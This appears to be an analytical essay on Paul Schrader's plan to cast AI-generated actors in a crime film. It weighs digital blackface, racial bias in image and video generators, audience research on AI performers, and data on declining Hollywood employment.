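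Animation is a closer comparison than novels, since animators also put a visible character on screen. In 2020, several white actors, including Jenny Slate of *Big Mouth*, gave up voicing Black or mixed-race characters. Slate said Black people should play Black characters in animation, and the producers of *The Simpsons* said they would stop using white actors for non-white characters. Animators can still draw Black characters without permission, but on many shows they now expect to hire Black actors to voice them.

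Schrader could do the same by hiring three Black actors to voice the brothers or to play the scenes for the software to copy. Black actors would then be paid for these roles, and they would regain some control over the script because they could refuse to say a line.

The effect on other films may matter more than what Schrader does with this one. If an actor tells a producer that a scene is degrading and asks for changes, the producer may listen if replacing the actor would take a month. If the producer can generate a substitute by the end of the week, the actor has much less power to insist, even if the producer never uses one. Black actors would have particular reason to worry, because American films have often offered them demeaning parts.

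### Digital blackface

In nineteenth-century minstrel shows, white performers darkened their faces with burnt cork and played Black people as fools. The shows made money from this imitation while theatres largely excluded Black performers. People who use the term "digital blackface" argue that something similar can happen when people who are not Black adopt Black images, voices or mannerisms in digital media.

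Joshua Lumpkin Green used the term "digital blackface" in a 2006 thesis about Black men in video games. The critic Lauren Michele Jackson popularized it in 2017 with a Teen Vogue essay about white people who use short clips of Black people to show their own reactions online. The idea is contentious because sharing a funny clip of a celebrity is very different from a minstrel show. Jackson wanted white people to notice how often they used Black faces to show exaggerated emotion, but she did not ask them to stop sharing pictures of Black people altogether.

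Virtual performers are closer to the original practice. In 2017, Cameron-James Wilson, a white British photographer, created a dark-skinned digital fashion model called Shudu. Critics, including Jackson, objected that a white man was profiting from the appearance of a Black woman who did not exist. Wilson replied that Shudu represented real dark-skinned models and was inspired by them. His reply answers the charge of mockery, but not the concern that Shudu could take work from real models.

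In August 2022, Capitol Records signed a virtual rapper called FN Meka and dropped it within days, after the activist group Industry Blackout accused the label of promoting stereotypes. Kyle the Hooligan, a Black rapper, said he had supplied the character's original voice and had never been paid.

The film would repeat blackface's exclusion of Black actors, because the three Black brothers' faces and voices would be generated. It could also repeat blackface's mockery, depending on the script and how the characters behave on screen. A cruel or violent character isn't automatically a caricature, and Schrader has written complicated violent men for fifty years. The four critical articles call his plan racist or accuse him of sidelining Black performers, but none uses the term "digital blackface".

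### Racial bias in the generators

If the brothers are Black, the model's training will also affect how they look, because the model has learned which faces, clothes and settings usually appear together. Most of the well-known tests of this effect are on image generators, which filmmakers use to design characters.

In 2023 Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass of Bloomberg generated more than 5,000 pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion. They made 300 for each of 14 jobs and three labels connected with crime, including "inmate" and "drug dealer". More than 80% of the "inmate" pictures showed people with darker skin, but people of colour made up less than half of inmates in the prison statistics Bloomberg used for comparison.

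This could affect the characters around the brothers more than the brothers themselves, whose race Schrader would specify. If he makes the brothers white but leaves the software to fill a prison yard or a drug den, most of the other criminals could be Black. He would have to check for this in every crowd scene. He might also have to correct how the software depicts South Central, which films have usually shown as Black, although most of its residents are now Latino.

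Specifying a character in more detail may not prevent stereotypes. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues asked for pictures of a wealthy African man and his house, and the results still tended to suggest poverty. Schrader could have the same trouble with a drug lord who lives like a banker. The setting that makes a clip follow its description more closely could make this worse by exaggerating whatever the model associates with the words "drug lord".

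The three brothers might also look too much alike. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2025), Nouar AlDahoul, Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki found that Stable Diffusion often made people of the same race resemble one another. For example, it gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards and traditional clothes. That tendency would make it even harder to keep the brothers' faces distinct.

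Video models have shown biases as well. In 2025 Wired ran 25 prompts ten times each through Sora, OpenAI's video model, and found that all the pilots were men and all the flight attendants were women. The test was small and gives more evidence about sex than race. All of these tests also used models that developers have since replaced, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for whatever Schrader uses, but they do suggest which biases to look for.

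Developers' corrections can go wrong too. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. It apparently did so because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. For most characters, a patient director can overcome these problems by starting from a carefully designed reference picture and rejecting stereotyped results. But he can only reject stereotypes he recognises, and a Black actor or co-director might notice one that Schrader missed.

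The large commercial AI video services commonly block sexual content and some kinds of graphic violence, and a film about a serial sex offender whose brothers are trying to kill him could run into both restrictions. Schrader could keep the most graphic material off screen, as many directors would anyway, or run a model on his own computers without the company's filters, though such a model may not be the best one for the brothers' faces.

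## Whether audiences will care about AI characters

In his May 2026 keynote, Schrader predicted that the "tip of the spear" would be a film that has a wholly AI protagonist and makes money. He imagined a generated star of the Clint Eastwood type. According to Westfield, he expected "carbon-based fools" to spend their money "empathizing and caring about silicon-based creations" and then to want the next one.

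Schrader dismissed the scepticism of Albert Cheng, the head of AI at Amazon MGM Studios, as fear, saying, "I think it is going to happen," Geo News reported. In March, Cheng had promised to "always use human writers, actors, directors", according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026). He told Masunaga (2026), in *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*, that work of any quality needs a person behind it. That doesn't rule out Schrader's film, because he would be that person.

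Cheng also has reasons to be careful. His division develops AI tools and funds filmmakers who try them. Soon after the conference, one of those filmmakers, Jorge Gutierrez, abandoned an animated series because of an online backlash. Cheng could believe that audiences will eventually accept AI stars and still not want his company to go first.

Schrader's prediction combines three questions: whether viewers can tell that a performer is generated, whether they feel for a character they know is generated, and whether they will pay to watch.

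### Whether viewers can tell

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell real videos of a person speaking from ones generated by models released between July 2025 and March 2026. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips, each showing one person, and labelled each clip real or fake. They correctly labelled 76% of the real clips but 52.6% of the generated ones.

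The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates this result. The volunteers called 52.6% of the generated clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones, so they were often noticing something. How often depended heavily on the model:

| Source of the clips | Labelled fake |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a frame of real video | 25.2% |
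| Real footage | 24.0% |

Each model's figure is based on only 107 to 132 answers, but the differences are large. Viewers labelled the LTX clips fake about as often as they did real footage. However, those clips started from a real person's face, which had to stay convincing for only five seconds.

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips of 8 to 12 seconds, half of them real. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 60% of the time. They recognized only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from typed descriptions as AI-generated. The figure was 55% for film scenes, but that category had just two such clips. Participants recognized 79% of the clips animated from a still picture, a method that generally produced the most convincing results in the later study. Newer models may explain some of the difference,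 although the clips also differed in content.

AI-generated faces are harder to detect in still images. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised only 20% of the faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic. But *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people classified both faces and voices significantly better than chance. In YouGov's 2025 US poll *AI and Filmmaking*, 41% thought they could spot an AI-generated character in a live-action film, 15% thought they couldn't, and 43% weren't sure.

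A feature gives viewers far more chances to notice a flaw than a five-second clip does. If a viewer notices a flaw in only 1% of shots, they will notice about seven flawed shots in a film with 712, the number assumed in the cost calculation. The volunteers also heard no sound, so the tests don't show whether a generated voice would reveal that a character is AI.

Schrader has discussed his plan in interviews, so he can't rely on audiences believing the actors are human. A convincing face is useful to him mainly because mistakes in it would distract people from the story.

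### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human and they suddenly find it eerie. They warm to it again only when the resemblance is nearly perfect. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley, and thought that movement made it deeper. Photorealistic characters have to be nearly perfect to avoid this effect, which drawn characters avoid by looking less human.

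Many AI-generated portraits seem to have crossed the uncanny valley. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat et al., 2026) reviews research in which people rated synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones, the opposite of what one would expect from Mori's idea for faces so close to human. It also describes a study in which people judged white AI faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces, an effect researchers call "AI hyperrealism". The effect may not apply equally to Black faces, probably because the training data contained more white ones, so it could depend on which version of the brothers Schrader uses.

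Hyperrealism may also be a disadvantage for a film star. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes one explanation for it, that synthetic faces seem more average and familiar than real ones, and less memorable. An average face may pass for real in a test, but a film star may benefit from a distinctive one, as Clint Eastwood did.

There is less evidence on faces that move and talk. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* (Becker, Conduit and colleagues, 2024) found that people perceived emotions on AI-synthesised moving faces much as they did in real video. Deepfakes often copy their movements from footage of a person, so this is weaker evidence about expressions that a model generates from scratch.

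In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, a lifelike AI presenter scored about the same as a real person on clarity, usefulness and engagement when viewers weren't told about the AI. An animated AI presenter scored lower on all three. If the lifelike presenter had been in the uncanny valley, it should have done worse than the animated one. But an actor playing a murderer has to show much more than the competence needed to explain how to look after a tooth.

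A film can succeed commercially even if its characters are eerie. Many critics found the digital people in *The Polar Express* (2004) creepy, but the film has grossed more than $300 million, including re-releases. Its Christmas setting, Tom Hanks and the popular children's book it was based on all helped.

### Whether viewers feel for a character they know is generated

The best argument for Schrader's plan is that audiences already care about characters who don't exist, such as the hero of *Taxi Driver*. According to *Support Artists Not Algorithms*, Eline Van der Velden, whose company created Tilly Norwood, compares AI characters with animation, puppets and computer graphics. Psychologists have repeatedly found that readers and viewers feel real empathy for characters they know to be fictional, according to *Noosemia* (2025).

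People need very little to see a character. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly all of them described the shapes as living beings, often as a bully and a couple trying to escape him. If people can take sides among shapes, they should be able to care about an AI-generated policeman.

*Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* raises the usual objection that animated characters have human voices and many digital characters copy a performer's movements, while Tilly Norwood has no human performer. A human voice can't be essential, because the story of a marriage near the start of Pixar's *Up*, one of the saddest sequences in animation, has almost no dialogue. But Pixar's animators decided how the old man would hold his balloon, and Heider and Simmel decided where the triangles would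 go in their animation. If Schrader accepts whatever expressions a model produces, nobody will have decided how the brothers' faces should move.

Schrader will still control the context in which viewers see each face. Soviet filmmakers of the 1920s claimed that viewers saw hunger or grief in the same blank face, depending on whether the next shot showed soup or a coffin. The original experiment is poorly documented and later attempts to repeat it have had mixed results, but editors still rely on the principle. A good script and editing could therefore make a mediocre generated performance more moving. This would help most with silent reactions and least with long arguments.

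Viewers are also less forgiving of photorealistic characters than of drawn ones. A cartoon can show a widow crying with two lines and a blue drop, but a photorealistic version needs wet eyes, uneven breathing and a mouth that moves correctly, and anyone who has seen a person cry may notice if one of these is wrong.

### What happens when viewers know

Several experiments keep the work the same and change what people believe about who made it. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) showed 30 people photographs of real faces and told them that some were fake. Participants saw smiles as less positive when they believed the photographs were fake, and brain recordings showed a weaker early emotional response. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, the same label had no such effect on angry faces. Schrader's film is about three brothers who hate one another, so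 knowing the actors are AI may not weaken the audience's response to their anger, but he presumably also wants the audience to feel something warmer at some point.

Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people real and generated faces with true labels, false labels or none, and also recorded their brain activity. They found no clear difference between the responses to real and generated faces. False labels changed a signal associated with reconsidering what one is looking at, but labels did not change the signal the researchers used to measure emotional engagement. This conflicts somewhat with the earlier result. Both studies had so few participants that they could have missed or exaggerated a modest effect, and both used still portraits with no story.

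Research on art more often finds that people respond less strongly to work they believe was made by AI. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* cites a study in which people reported stronger emotions from identical video art or music when they believed the artist was human. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes similar results for pictures, mostly of suffering or other serious subjects, and notes that researchers still need to find out whether the same is true of film.

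Audiences may be more forgiving of AI in stories. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, which was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. The labels had no reliable effect on readers' enjoyment, their ratings of creativity and originality, or their willingness to recommend the story. Readers who thought the author had put in more effort enjoyed the story more, even when they believed the author was an AI. If film audiences behave the same way, Schrader would do better to talk about months of work on the brothers' faces than about not having to pay AI actors.

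*The reel deal*, an experiment with 500 people, found no bias against AI-generated film pitches, including ones in which AI had chosen the director and cast. The participants judged an outline and a list of names, which is very different from watching an AI actor for an hour and a half.

In the dental study, the lifelike presenter's engagement scores fell significantly once viewers knew about the AI, although its scores for clarity and usefulness showed no clear change. A drama depends on engagement more than an instructional video does, since viewers can learn how to rinse from a presenter they don't care about.

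More time with an AI character might reduce the problem. In *Feeling Sorry for Someone?*, Kanero and Azmat (2026) had 184 people listen to short or long podcast episodes with AI hosts, and told only some of them that the hosts were AI. Those who knew were less inclined to credit the hosts with agency (the ability to plan and act). But people who listened for longer, especially empathic people, were more inclined to credit the hosts with experience (the ability to feel). A feature film is long enough for something similar to happen. The result is tentative, because it comes from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes.

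People's general opinions of AI also predict their reactions to particular works less well than one might expect. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated, and were asked to name a favourite. AI-generated pictures made up 47% of the favourites among those most hostile to AI art and 60% among those most favourable to it.

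The same study shows why this may not help Schrader. People thought their own favourite picture was human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. Many of the hostile respondents who chose an AI picture therefore thought they were choosing a person's work. Viewers of *Three Guns at Dawn* won't be able to make that mistake about the brothers, though they can still credit Schrader for what they like in the film.

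Some sceptics change their minds when they see finished films. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible*, went to an AI film festival expecting rubbish and was surprised by how much humanity was on screen. This is one critic's reaction to films selected by a festival, but it concerns actual films, unlike most of the experiments.

### What people say they would watch

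Polling is discouraging for Schrader. On 8 October 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 5,382 British adults how their interest in a live-action film would change "if you knew one of the characters was played by an AI-generated actor". According to Echo Group's summary, 60% said they would be less likely to watch it, including 44% who said much less likely, while only 5% said more likely. The backlash against Tilly Norwood just before the poll may have made the answers more negative, but the question was about only one AI character, and Schrader plans at least three.

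A National Research Group survey found that 56% of people thought AI actors would never be as good as human ones, while 7% thought they already were, TheWrap reported. US consumers are most uncomfortable with uses of AI that replace actors, whether with digital replicas or synthetic performers, according to Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026). About a third were indifferent to AI in production. More people were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI sound effects, visual effects, animation and dubbing. If Schrader called his film animation, as the producer of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* does when dealing with cinemas, it might get a slightly warmer reception.

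These surveys are about hypothetical films, but many Britons have seen AI actors in advertisements. Of those who have, 76% dislike them and 68% find them less convincing than human actors, according to YouGov's *Half of Britons have seen AI-generated actors in ads*. These reactions may not carry over to film, because few people like advertisements much to begin with, and an AI actor made cheaply for an advertisement may be worse than one in a film that someone has spent a year on.

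Familiarity may eventually make AI actors more acceptable. Fordham University reported that the communications scholar Paul Levinson predicted at the start of 2024 that people would stop caring much whether they were watching a generated image or a real person. But Luminate found that interest in AI-written films and shows fell in every generation between May and November 2025, and that older people were the most opposed. Young people may not be receptive either, since they were the most critical age group in Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026).

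Still, a cheap film can make money even if most people refuse to see it. If *Three Guns at Dawn* cost $750,000 to make and the same amount to advertise, and cinemas kept half of each $12 ticket, the film would break even after selling 250,000 tickets, fewer than one for every thousand American adults. A poll can't reliably detect so small an audience, but poor results can discourage distributors and cinemas from taking the film.

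### What people have paid for

By early December 2026, no published box-office figures showed that a realistic film with generated leads had made a profit. The Chinese fantasy *Sanxingdui* had weak advance sales. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened only on 4 December. Human actors voice its characters, so a success would not fully test Schrader's prediction.

Short AI videos have a much larger audience. In November, the director Zhang Yimou told a festival in Xiamen that travellers in Chinese stations and airports were absorbed in AI-generated videos and micro-dramas, which are serials in very short episodes. ChinaTechNews' *At Film Festival, Director Zhang Yimou Says AI Will Threaten Cinema* (2026) reports that he asked why people would go to a cinema when they could watch free videos that sometimes paid them small rewards. This shows that AI characters can hold people's attention, at least for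 a few minutes on a phone, but not that people will pay to watch them, because these videos are free.

A few people have paid for AI-generated songs in music, which Schrader says AI is hitting first. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", a song by an AI-generated country act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. It needed only about 3,000 sales, because few people still buy downloads. The ranking doesn't show that the song was widely popular, and a record set by an AI film might not show wide popularity either.

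Cheap films with human actors are doing very well. *Obsession*, a horror film by the YouTuber Curry Barker, cost less than $1 million, and its US takings rose by 10% in its third weekend, when most films' takings are falling quickly, Masunaga reports. That same weekend, *Backrooms*, a $10 million film by the 20-year-old YouTuber Kane Parsons, opened with $81.4 million in the United States and Canada. These results support Schrader's view that a film doesn't need a famous cast or a huge budget, but they don't support replacing human actors with AI.

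Curiosity could also make the first film with an AI protagonist a hit. *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement* reports that an AI label made young TikTok users more inclined to keep watching a clip. The researchers attributed this to novelty and warned against reading it as a general preference for AI content. People might buy a ticket to *Three Guns at Dawn* for the same reason. Schrader's prediction that they will "want the next one" is harder to fulfill, because a second film with the same generated star will be less of a novelty.

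### Whether a star needs a life off screen

Audiences often return to a star partly because they feel they know the person, a one-sided attachment that psychologists call a parasocial bond. The Ankler argues that such bonds with people like Julia Roberts and Tom Hanks put AI actors at the limit of what viewers will accept. An AI actor has no childhood, marriage or past interviews for viewers to learn about unless somebody invents them.

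Creators can invent a life story for an AI character. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer who appeared in 2016 with a made-up life in Los Angeles, has 3.3 million followers on TikTok and 2.3 million on Instagram, according to TheWrap. But following an account is free, so those numbers don't show whether people would pay to see an AI character in a film. EMARKETER's *AI actress Tilly Norwood won’t be Hollywood’s next big star* cites a YouGov finding that 43% of adults worldwide wouldn't trust an AI influencer. That figure is probably less damaging for Schrader than for advertisers, because audiences don't need to trust a film star the way they need to trust someone recommending a product.

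Hatsune Miku is a stronger case, because people buy tickets to see her. She is a Japanese virtual singer, launched in 2007 as the face of a voice synthesiser, and her image appears at concerts with live musicians. She has almost no official biography, and her fans have supplied much of her personality and write many of her songs. The synthesiser used recordings of a human voice actor, Saki Fujita.

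Fans can become attached to the hidden performer behind a character. Kizuna AI, an animated YouTube character who claimed to be an artificial intelligence, was played by a woman whose identity the company kept secret. Many fans accepted the pretense that she was an AI, but objected when the company began using additional voice actors for her in 2019.

Film stars of the kind Schrader imagines may need less of a private life than influencers do. Most people who went to see Clint Eastwood knew him mainly as a man who squinted, said little and won gunfights, all of which they could have learned from his films. A generated actor could build a similar reputation by playing similar parts, if the first few films were good enough for people to remember him.

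The studio Square Pictures planned to cast Aki Ross, the photorealistic computer-animated heroine of its 2001 film *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, in other films as though she were an actress. Human performers supplied her voice and movements. The film cost about $137 million and took in about $85 million, and Aki Ross never starred in another feature. Critics disliked the story as well as the stiff faces, so the film may not have failed mainly because she was artificial. The studio could not afford to test this with a second film at that cost, but Schrader might be able to.

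## Whether acting jobs are gone

Asked about AI's impact on employment, Schrader said, "Those jobs are gone, babe," The A.V. Club reports. He did not say whether he meant the parts in *Three Guns at Dawn*, work for extras, acting as an occupation or film jobs in general. The remark is close to true of his own film but false of acting as a whole. In his letter to MovieMaker, he played down the film as a technological experiment but insisted that Hollywood cannot stop AI from replacing jobs, according to Giacomazzo.

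### The jobs on this film

If Schrader generates every face and voice, no actor will play the brothers or any other character. La Biennale di Venezia lists eight actors in the main cast of *The Basics of Philosophy*, so a conventional version of the crime film might have employed about as many, plus a crew to light, dress and film them.

Whether those people have lost anything depends on what Schrader would have done without AI. He had already failed to get the film made, and if he had given up, nobody would have worked on it. But he says he could have found Black performers who weren't famous. If he would eventually have hired them, they have lost those parts to AI.

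He still plans to make his other films with human casts, so he evidently doesn't think actors are finished in his own work.

### Acting as an occupation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 67,500 acting jobs in 2025 and expects the same number in 2035. It projects about 6,300 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. But it warns that AI "may replace some actors in certain subfields".

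Many of these jobs are outside film. Theatre companies provide 10% of them and amusement parks and arcades 7%, while 23% of actors are self-employed. The Bureau also counts jobs rather than days of work, so the total could hold steady even if actors worked fewer days a year.

The median wage for actors was $29.05 an hour in May 2025. Two years earlier it was $20.50, according to an older survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This 42% rise may not mean that actors are better off. The median goes up when low-paid jobs disappear, even if nobody gets a raise, and neither figure includes the self-employed or shows how many hours anyone worked.

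The older survey estimated employment at 62,560, again without the self-employed. Removing them from the 2025 figure leaves about 52,000, an apparent fall of 17%. But the older estimate had a standard error of 11.2%, so the true number in 2023 could plausibly have been between 49,000 and 76,000. These figures can't show whether acting employment fell, but they do show that tens of thousands of Americans still had acting jobs in 2025.

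### Film work in general

Overall film employment has fallen a long way. The table uses monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) for private-sector payroll jobs in film and video production. They cover crew and office staff as well as actors, but not freelancers who are legally self-employed.

| Month | US production jobs | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 244,800 | Last month before the pandemic shutdowns |
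| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak of the streaming boom |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Productions restarting |
| May 2025 | 193,400 | Google releases Veo 3, a video model with sound |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

The industry lost 36% of its jobs between October 2022 and February 2026, but 2022 was an exceptional year. Measured from February 2020, the fall is 24%. The decline has probably continued since, because the broader film and sound recording industries lost another 3,600 jobs in June (Manfredi, 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*).

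The decline has been worse in Los Angeles. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) describes a November county analysis that found entertainment employment down 36% since 2022 and theatrical film production down 52% between 2019 and 2025. FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates local film permits, counted 4,171 days of location shooting in the third quarter of 2026, 4.8% fewer than a year earlier. Filming fell even though an expanded state tax credit had sharply increased the production it supports, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026).

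In Duke University's blog series on AI and film, Hannan makes a similar claim about the county, that film and television employment there has fallen by more than a quarter since 2022. The most likely source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics. No Film School's *Hollywood Is Dying* cites the Bureau for figures showing that the county's film employment fell 30%, from 142,000 to around 100,000, in the two years to the end of 2024. The Washington Times (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, gives the same numbers and specifies that they include sound recording. Another possible source is a study by Otis College, an art school in Los Angeles, which put entertainment employment in 2024 at 25% below its 2022 peak, according to the Oman Observer's *Hollywood Has Not Recovered Jobs Lost During Strikes, Report* (2025).

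Either way, the claim is correct, and by November 2026 it was an understatement. Hannan then writes that production jobs fell "over 35%" from October 2022 to February 2026. That figure matches the national series in the table, though readers could easily mistake it for another Los Angeles figure. Neither statistic measures the effect of AI, although both appear in an article about it.

### Why the jobs disappeared

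The decline began before AI could plausibly have caused it. By April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and no video model could produce a convincing actor, the industry had lost 37,300 jobs, more than a third of its eventual losses.

Streaming companies spent heavily to attract subscribers, then cut back when subscriptions didn't cover the cost. American companies premiered 42% fewer series in the first quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2022, according to Señal News' *Production in Hollywood plunges to historic lows*. In Los Angeles County, the number of scripted films and shows fell from 228 in 2022 to 157 in 2024, as TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* reports.

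The 2023 strikes then stopped much of the remaining work. Production employment fell by 47,700 between April and October, and only 28,700 of those jobs had returned by the following February. The Milken Institute (2025), a Californian think tank, found that entertainment workers in the state averaged 28.5 hours a week at $30.84 an hour in 2023, but 27.3 hours at $27.38 in the first eleven months of 2024. Their average weekly pay therefore fell by 15%, from about $879 to $747.

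Studios were also moving work abroad. A report commissioned by several Hollywood unions found that the share of cast and crew on major studio films who worked on productions shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*. For television, the share fell from 86% to 58%. The unions want government help to keep production at home, so they have reason to stress this cause. Variety's *Hollywood's Mass Exodus* also describes foreign competition as a trend of 20 or 30 years that became urgent when the streaming bubble burst. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) reports that production spending was falling internationally in 2026, so some of the jobs lost in Los Angeles have not moved elsewhere.

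These causes overlap too much for anyone to measure precisely how much each contributed. For example, a studio might cut American jobs by canceling one series and moving another to London in the same round of budget decisions.

The dates give a rough idea of AI's share. Of the 103,900 production jobs lost between the peak and February 2026, 95,700 had gone by May 2025, when Veo 3 came out. Only 8% of the loss came afterwards, and AI may not have caused all of that. But AI's share could also be higher than 8%, because AI was already speeding up some visual effects work before Veo 3, and it can lead to job losses before anyone uses it. In February 2024 the filmmaker Tyler Perry halted an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio after seeing demonstrations of OpenAI's Sora. Employment might also have recovered by now without AI.

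Press reports often overlook that employment figures don't record why anyone lost a job. People Matters, for example, follows claims about AI replacing layers of animation work with state figures showing that Los Angeles County lost 6,700 film and sound jobs in the year to May 2026. The two may be connected, but the figures don't show that. The California Employment Development Department reported a drop of 4,000 jobs in April alone, which looks more like productions finishing than gradual automation.

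### How to isolate the effect of AI

Economists usually approach this with a difference-in-differences comparison. They take one group of workers that a technology could affect and a similar group that it could not, then measure how both changed after the technology arrived:

effect = (change in exposed group) − (change in comparison group)

Suppose paid days fell by 30% for extras and by 20% for speaking actors on the same kinds of production. A streaming bust or a strike should reduce work for both groups, so the 10-percentage-point difference would be the estimate of AI's effect. The estimate is only good if nothing else reduced work more for extras than for speaking actors.

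*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, by Kim, Jin and Lee, applies this idea to Pixiv, a website for anime and manga artwork. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not rely on AI posted significantly less work, while comic artists were less affected. The researchers attribute this to comics needing the same style from one picture to the next, which was hard to produce with the software. AI-generated films have a similar problem keeping faces the same from shot to shot. If the parallel holds, actors in single shots and short advertisements should lose work before actors in features, and feature actors will be less protected as character consistency improves.

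*Creative work in the age of generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) looked at artists more broadly, comparing occupations more and less exposed to language models. It found no clear collapse in earnings in the more exposed ones. The results for employment were ambiguous, and hours changed more clearly than pay, perhaps because people were experimenting with new tools. The data ran only to 2024.

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), the most direct attempt to explain Hollywood's losses, found that film, TV and sound employment in California had fallen by 29.6% since late 2022. It attributed about 57,000 of the 114,000 jobs lost across the state's creative industries to conditions peculiar to California, and the rest to national and industry trends. If Californian companies had been replacing people with AI faster than companies elsewhere, the losses peculiar to the state should have been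 worst in the industries most exposed to AI, but they weren't. Nationally, writers and artists, whose tasks language models can most easily do, gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them. The study concluded that AI was not responsible for the decline.

This is good evidence about writers and office staff but much weaker evidence about actors. The exposure scores rate how far AI can do a job's tasks, and all three date from 2021 to 2024, before Veo 3 came out. An actor's tasks include auditioning, memorising lines and rehearsing. A video model does none of these, but it can still generate a shot of a man in a doorway with a gun. If a method rates actors as barely exposed, any decline in their employment will count as evidence against an effect of AI. The researchers also interviewed more than 20 creative professionals but chose none of them from acting.

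No published study appears to have made the comparison for screen actors. Payroll companies and the union have records of who worked, on which production and for how many days. A researcher with access to them could compare crowd work with speaking parts before and after each new generation of video models.

### Which actors are losing work

**Extras.** The best-documented case is *The Old Stories: Moses*, the Ben Kingsley series. The set had room for only 20 extras, and AI turned them into hundreds, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. The director, Jon Erwin, also used AI to create crowds of thousands for *House of David*. Asked about the people this displaced, he said that *Moses* "would have never been made otherwise". That is a fair answer for a biblical epic shot in a week, but a weaker one for a courtroom drama whose producer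 can afford 100 extras and books 20. Nobody publishes a count of days worked by extras, so the total loss is unknown. Of the four possible meanings of Schrader's remark, "extras' jobs are going" has the most evidence, although "gone" is too strong even here.

**Voice and dubbing.** In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*. The family of the late James Earl Jones had approved it, but the union said the company had replaced voice actors' work without bargaining over the change. Later that year Amazon put AI-generated English dubs on several anime titles and withdrew some after an outcry. Hannan notes that *Emilia Pérez* used AI to extend a lead actress's vocal range, but the actress still sang the part. A majority in a YouGov poll accepted AI for dubbing and translation, so audiences may object less when AI replaces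 dubbing actors than when it replaces stars. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, by contrast, hired people to voice its generated characters.

**Commercials.** In June 2025 the betting company Kalshi showed an advertisement whose cast was entirely AI-generated during the NBA Finals. It reportedly cost about $2,000. A conventional version would have needed a dozen or so performers, though Kalshi might not have made the ad at a conventional price. The ad was thirty seconds of unrelated, shouting characters, which suits the software because no face has to look the same twice. Actors have often paid the rent between films with commercials, so losing that work could push people out of the profession even if film roles survive.

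**Stunt and body doubles.** Long before generative AI, effects artists put actors' faces on doubles and digital bodies under falling cars. AI has more recently begun to replace younger doubles. Erwin used it to make Kingsley look like a young Moses, where an earlier production might have cast another actor. There is little documented evidence of AI replacing stunt performers, but they may be vulnerable because generating a fall avoids both the fee and the risk of injury. Actors have one of the highest injury rates of any occupation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

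For supporting and lead roles, the cases are mostly the all-AI films already described, and few of them clearly displaced actors. Koosha could not safely have filmed *Dreams of Violets* in Iran, and *Hell Grind* was an advertisement for software. *Three Guns at Dawn* would be a more serious case, because its makers looked for human actors first.

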